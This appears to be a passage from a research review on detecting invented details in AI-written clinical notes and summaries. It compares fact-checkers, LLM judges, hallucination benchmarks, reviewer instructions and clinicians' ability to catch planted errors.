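Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients, some written by doctors and some by Llama. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label counted as correct. On Llama's summaries, the best versions of VeriFact agreed with the majority label for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of short claims. Fox and colleagues report that the best figure in the later journal version is 93.2%.

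Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, since two clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5% of statements. That figure is for short claims, on which VeriFact scored only 88.8%. Two people who make mistakes also agree with each other less often than each of them is right. If both are right 94% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on about 89% of statements (0.94² + 0.06²). By this rough calculation, a single clinician would do better than VeriFact on short claims and about as well on sentences.

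High agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are supported. If VeriFact's verdicts on the example summary are correct, a checker that accepted every claim would be right about 90% of them and catch no inventions. The share of unsupported statements a checker catches is therefore a better measure of how well it finds invented details than its overall agreement with clinicians.

### Entailment classifiers and LLM judges

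VeriFact's last step uses an LLM judge. The main alternative is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the second follows from the first. It gives each statement a score, and any statement that scores below a chosen threshold counts as unsupported.

Classifiers usually take less compute to run than LLM judges, but the labels in their training data determine what they count as support. If the labels follow the "most likely true" definition of entailment, a classifier may learn to treat a description of a kitchen as support for mentioning a sink. An LLM judge can output reasons for its verdicts and apply a new rule for each task, such as that the transcript must support any stock phrase, but small changes to the rule can greatly change its verdicts.

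A detector whose flags are very reliable can still miss most errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results for several detectors on answers based on supplied documents. The detector from the AI company Vectara flagged only 26.9% of the answers that contained a hallucination, though every answer it flagged did contain one. Another method, RT4CHART, flagged 71.8% of the answers with hallucinations, and 84.5% of its flags were correct.

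LLM judges were fairly good at detecting added or altered details in a different test, though its results aren't directly comparable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the audit of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single error and measured how reliably eight designs of LLM judge gave the faulty note the lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered details, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can check an added statement against the transcript but has no statement to check when a detail is missing.

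That is encouraging for catching invented details, which always appear in the note. But the test is easier than real use, where a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The results also combine all kinds of additions and alterations, so they do not show whether typical additions were harder to detect.

The choice of judge matters too, as the gap between Kimi and DeepSeek on implausible data showed. Kochelka and colleagues also tried other judges on the same hand-scored outputs, and Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human scores (0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with more reasoning, scoring 0.739 at high effort and 0.750 at low. A judge can agree well with people overall and still have a bias like the one they found in Kimi.

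### What the general benchmarks count as an error

Two well-known benchmarks measure how faithful models are to documents. FACTS Grounding, from Google, gives a model a text of up to 32,000 tokens and requires a detailed answer that the text fully supports. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists scores for 13 models, with an average of 0.702 and a high of 0.878 for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced that preview, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

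Google later combined this test with others in the FACTS Benchmark Suite. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first and that no model scored above about 70% overall. The overall score also covers answers from memory and from web searches, so a model could lose points without misreporting a document.

On Vectara's leaderboard, more than 100 models summarise articles, and Vectara's own classifier, HHEM-2.3, scores the summaries (DEV.co, *hallucination-leaderboard*). The test set has grown from 1,000 to over 7,700 articles (Plushcap, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*).

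A classifier that misses many hallucinations makes the published rates too low. Suppose 8% of a model's summaries contain something unsupported and the classifier finds 27% of these, as Vectara's detector did in the Wizwand table. The leaderboard would show a rate of about 2%. The ranking would still be right if the classifier missed the same share for every model, but a model whose inventions are more typical could look better than it is. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues give the limitations of current detectors as a reason for their newer work.

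In principle, both benchmarks count an invented typical detail as an error, like any other unsupported statement. But a single score cannot show how many errors were invented typical details, or how often a document lacked a typical detail that the model could have invented. Neither benchmark therefore provides a false-report rate for typical details.

### The same notes under four standards

In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues measured how much a checker's strictness affects the result. They took 115 of the 565 notes, in which Claude Opus 5 had found 1,295 suspected errors, and compared the verdicts under four standards.

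Under the strict instruction, the reviewing model had to reject a suspected error if it could defend the note at all or was in doubt. Grounds for rejection included paraphrase, normal documentation convention, justified clinical inference and clinical unimportance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to uphold any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. For Claude Opus 5, the notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same and only the instruction changed.

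| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on 902 suspected errors, all from rejecting to upholding. The choice of model mattered less, although GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 when both had the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues don't treat any of the four rates as the true one, because they had no independent answer key.

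The strict panel also upheld some kinds of suspected error more often than others. Across all 5,898 suspected errors in the full audit, it upheld 32.2% of those about a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those about invented facts, but only 8.0% of those about a patient's history written up as an examination. These percentages are shares of the suspected errors, not of all the facts in the notes.

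Fox and colleagues attribute the high rates to how easy the errors are to check, since a dose either matches the transcript or doesn't. A patient's account that a scribe moved under "examination" is harder to judge. The patient did say that the rash was red, so a strict reviewer can defend the wording and overlook the implied claim that a clinician saw the rash. Alternatively, the search for this error may have flagged cases with weaker evidence.

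The strict instruction may also make reviewers especially likely to miss typical invented details. "In no acute distress" is a normal documentation convention, and "chest clear" may look like a justified inference, even if nobody observed either. A reviewer who follows the instruction could excuse both because such phrases are usual. Fox and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could plant typical and unusual inventions in the same notes and compare how many of each a strict and a lenient reviewer uphold.

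### What this means for a published error rate

Two vendors could report errors in 28% and 97% of the same notes if their reviewers followed different instructions. A published rate therefore means little without those instructions, and two rates are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

Human review has the same problem. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors or disregarded minor ones, or some of the automatic flags may have been wrong. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In Augnito's evaluation, the rate of flagged content fell to about a quarter once reasonable inferences counted as supported.

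A fair comparison requires the same procedure for every product, but the ranking may still depend on which procedure is used. Under the strict instruction, the panel upheld a share of suspected errors 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C changed places. Fox and colleagues ran the panel only once, so it is unclear how much its verdicts would vary on a second run.

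Researchers who publish a rate for typical details should at least state whether they count stock phrases and likely inferences as supported. Publishing the rate both ways would be more useful, because the difference would show how much of the result depends on statements that are merely typical.

### Do clinicians agree on what is an error?

Clinicians often disagree about whether an error flagged in a note is genuine. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians made this judgment. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which counts as only fair. A checker cannot closely match the judgments of clinicians as a group if they disagree with each other.

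In VeriFact's test, clinicians judging short claims from Llama's summaries agreed with one another 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34.0% of the time on claims that at least one of the three had called "not supported". Some drop is inevitable because the second figure excludes claims that all three accepted. When two clinicians agree and the third dissents, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives an agreement rate of 33%. The 34.0% figure therefore suggests that all three rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported.

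Reviewers disagree most about subtle errors. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, judged whether errors inserted into medical answers were clinically meaningful. Two reviewers rated each answer. They agreed on 69.2% of 117 cases, but on only 36.1% of 36 subtler changes. Reviewers answering at random, with the same share of "yes" answers, would have agreed about 55% of the time.

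Narrower questions and written rules seem to improve agreement. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, ratings agreed in 22 of 24 cases on whether a particular diagnosis had carried over into a summary. In the companion paper to the scribe audit, two models that graded the importance of facts without a written rule had an agreement of 0.18. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rule, but the models and facts were also different.

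To answer "Is this a genuine error?", a reviewer has to consider the source, how notes are usually written and the possible harm to the patient. Two reviewers can answer the narrower question "Did anyone on the recording examine the chest?" by checking the recording, and the answer is enough to decide whether "chest clear" was an observation.

### What do people catch in AI drafts?

Experiments with planted errors can show what people miss, because researchers know where the errors are. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies.

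On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe.

According to epocrates, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, so some of the physicians may not have looked closely. But that does not explain every miss. At most nine physicians sent any one faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in.

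These errors included wrong facts and harmful omissions. The study shows that physicians overlook many errors in AI drafts, but the published summaries do not break the results down by how plausible the errors were, so they do not show whether physicians overlook typical errors more often.

People can also follow a wrong suggestion even when they can see the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

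This suggests that having the source available is not enough to prevent errors. But the radiologists may have followed the suggestion because they trusted the system, whether or not the suggestion fitted their expectations. A rating also requires judging a whole picture, while a reviewer who checks "chest clear" can search the transcript for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion* found no studies that directly tested whether fluent text makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

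### Do reviewers miss typical details because they expect them?

Reviewers notice some invented typical details. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations in the scribe's notes. Their examples included smoking status, living arrangements and blood pressure, which are common in clinical notes but which nobody had discussed. Some staff also noticed that the scribe tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. But the survey does not show how many errors staff missed.

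Checking the source can reveal even a very plausible error. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of diabetes medication. A rater went back to the full record and found that this reason was invented. It would probably have looked fine to anyone who read only the summary.

Such checks take time, however. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling statements for VeriFact, or about two and a half minutes per verdict. At that rate, checking the 30 claims in the summary about the man with the infected bile ducts would take over an hour. Doctors who sign notes between appointments don't have that much time, so they may miss errors because they never check the source.

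A reviewer may miss an invented typical detail for at least two reasons, which can occur together. The reviewer may expect the same detail the model supplied and accept "chest clear" without doubting it, or may be too rushed to catch any error that doesn't stand out. More time would help a rushed reviewer, but one who expects the detail might need a prompt to check specific statements, such as every examination finding.

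A test with planted typical and bizarre errors could separate the two explanations only if it also recorded whether each reviewer opened the relevant part of the transcript. Haste is an unlikely explanation if reviewers read the passage, find no examination in it and still approve "chest clear". If they catch nearly every typical error once they open the transcript, the main problem is that they do not open it.

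The notes should also include typical statements that the transcript does support, such as "chest clear" after a doctor has listened and reported nothing wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags every examination finding would get a perfect score. The scribe audit had this problem, because its two clinicians accepted nearly every suspected error they saw.
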